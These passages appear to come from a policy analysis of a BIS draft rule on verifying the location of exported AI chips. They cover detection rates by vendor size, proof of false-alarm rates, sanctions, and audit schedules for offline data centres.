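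The draft handles large vendors less well. If smugglers diverted 1% of a million chips, a method that detected 95% of the diverted chips would miss 500. At the same rates, it would miss two or three for a vendor with 5,000 chips. BIS might therefore set a stricter limit for large vendors. It would also find it hard to withdraw approval from a method used on most of the world's exported AI chips, so it would need a milder sanction it could credibly use, such as extra inspections at Nvidia's expense.

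For a start-up with 5,000 chips to export, the same trial would cost $200 per chip. Even with BIS's free protocol, the start-up would have trouble proving its false-alarm rate. A vendor with no false alarms still needs about 3,000 chip-years of use to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per thousand chips a year. A trial with 100 chips would take 30 years. The start-up's 5,000 chips would supply the evidence in about seven months of customer use, but it can't export them without approval. BIS could grant provisional approval after the diversion test and judge false alarms during the first year of sales.

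An offline data centre can't respond to a landmark. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits as the alternative. These audits can fit the evidence format, because an inspector can isolate a server, bring in a random number on a memory stick and take away the chip's signed reply. The 30-day limit is harder to meet. If diversions happened on random days, even a perfect yearly audit would detect only about 8% of them within 30 days, so inspectors would have to visit every month.

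BIS could allow offline sites 90 days and send inspectors quarterly. But smugglers would then have a reason to declare their sites offline. To prevent that, BIS would have to approve each site's offline status before export and limit how many chips the site could hold.
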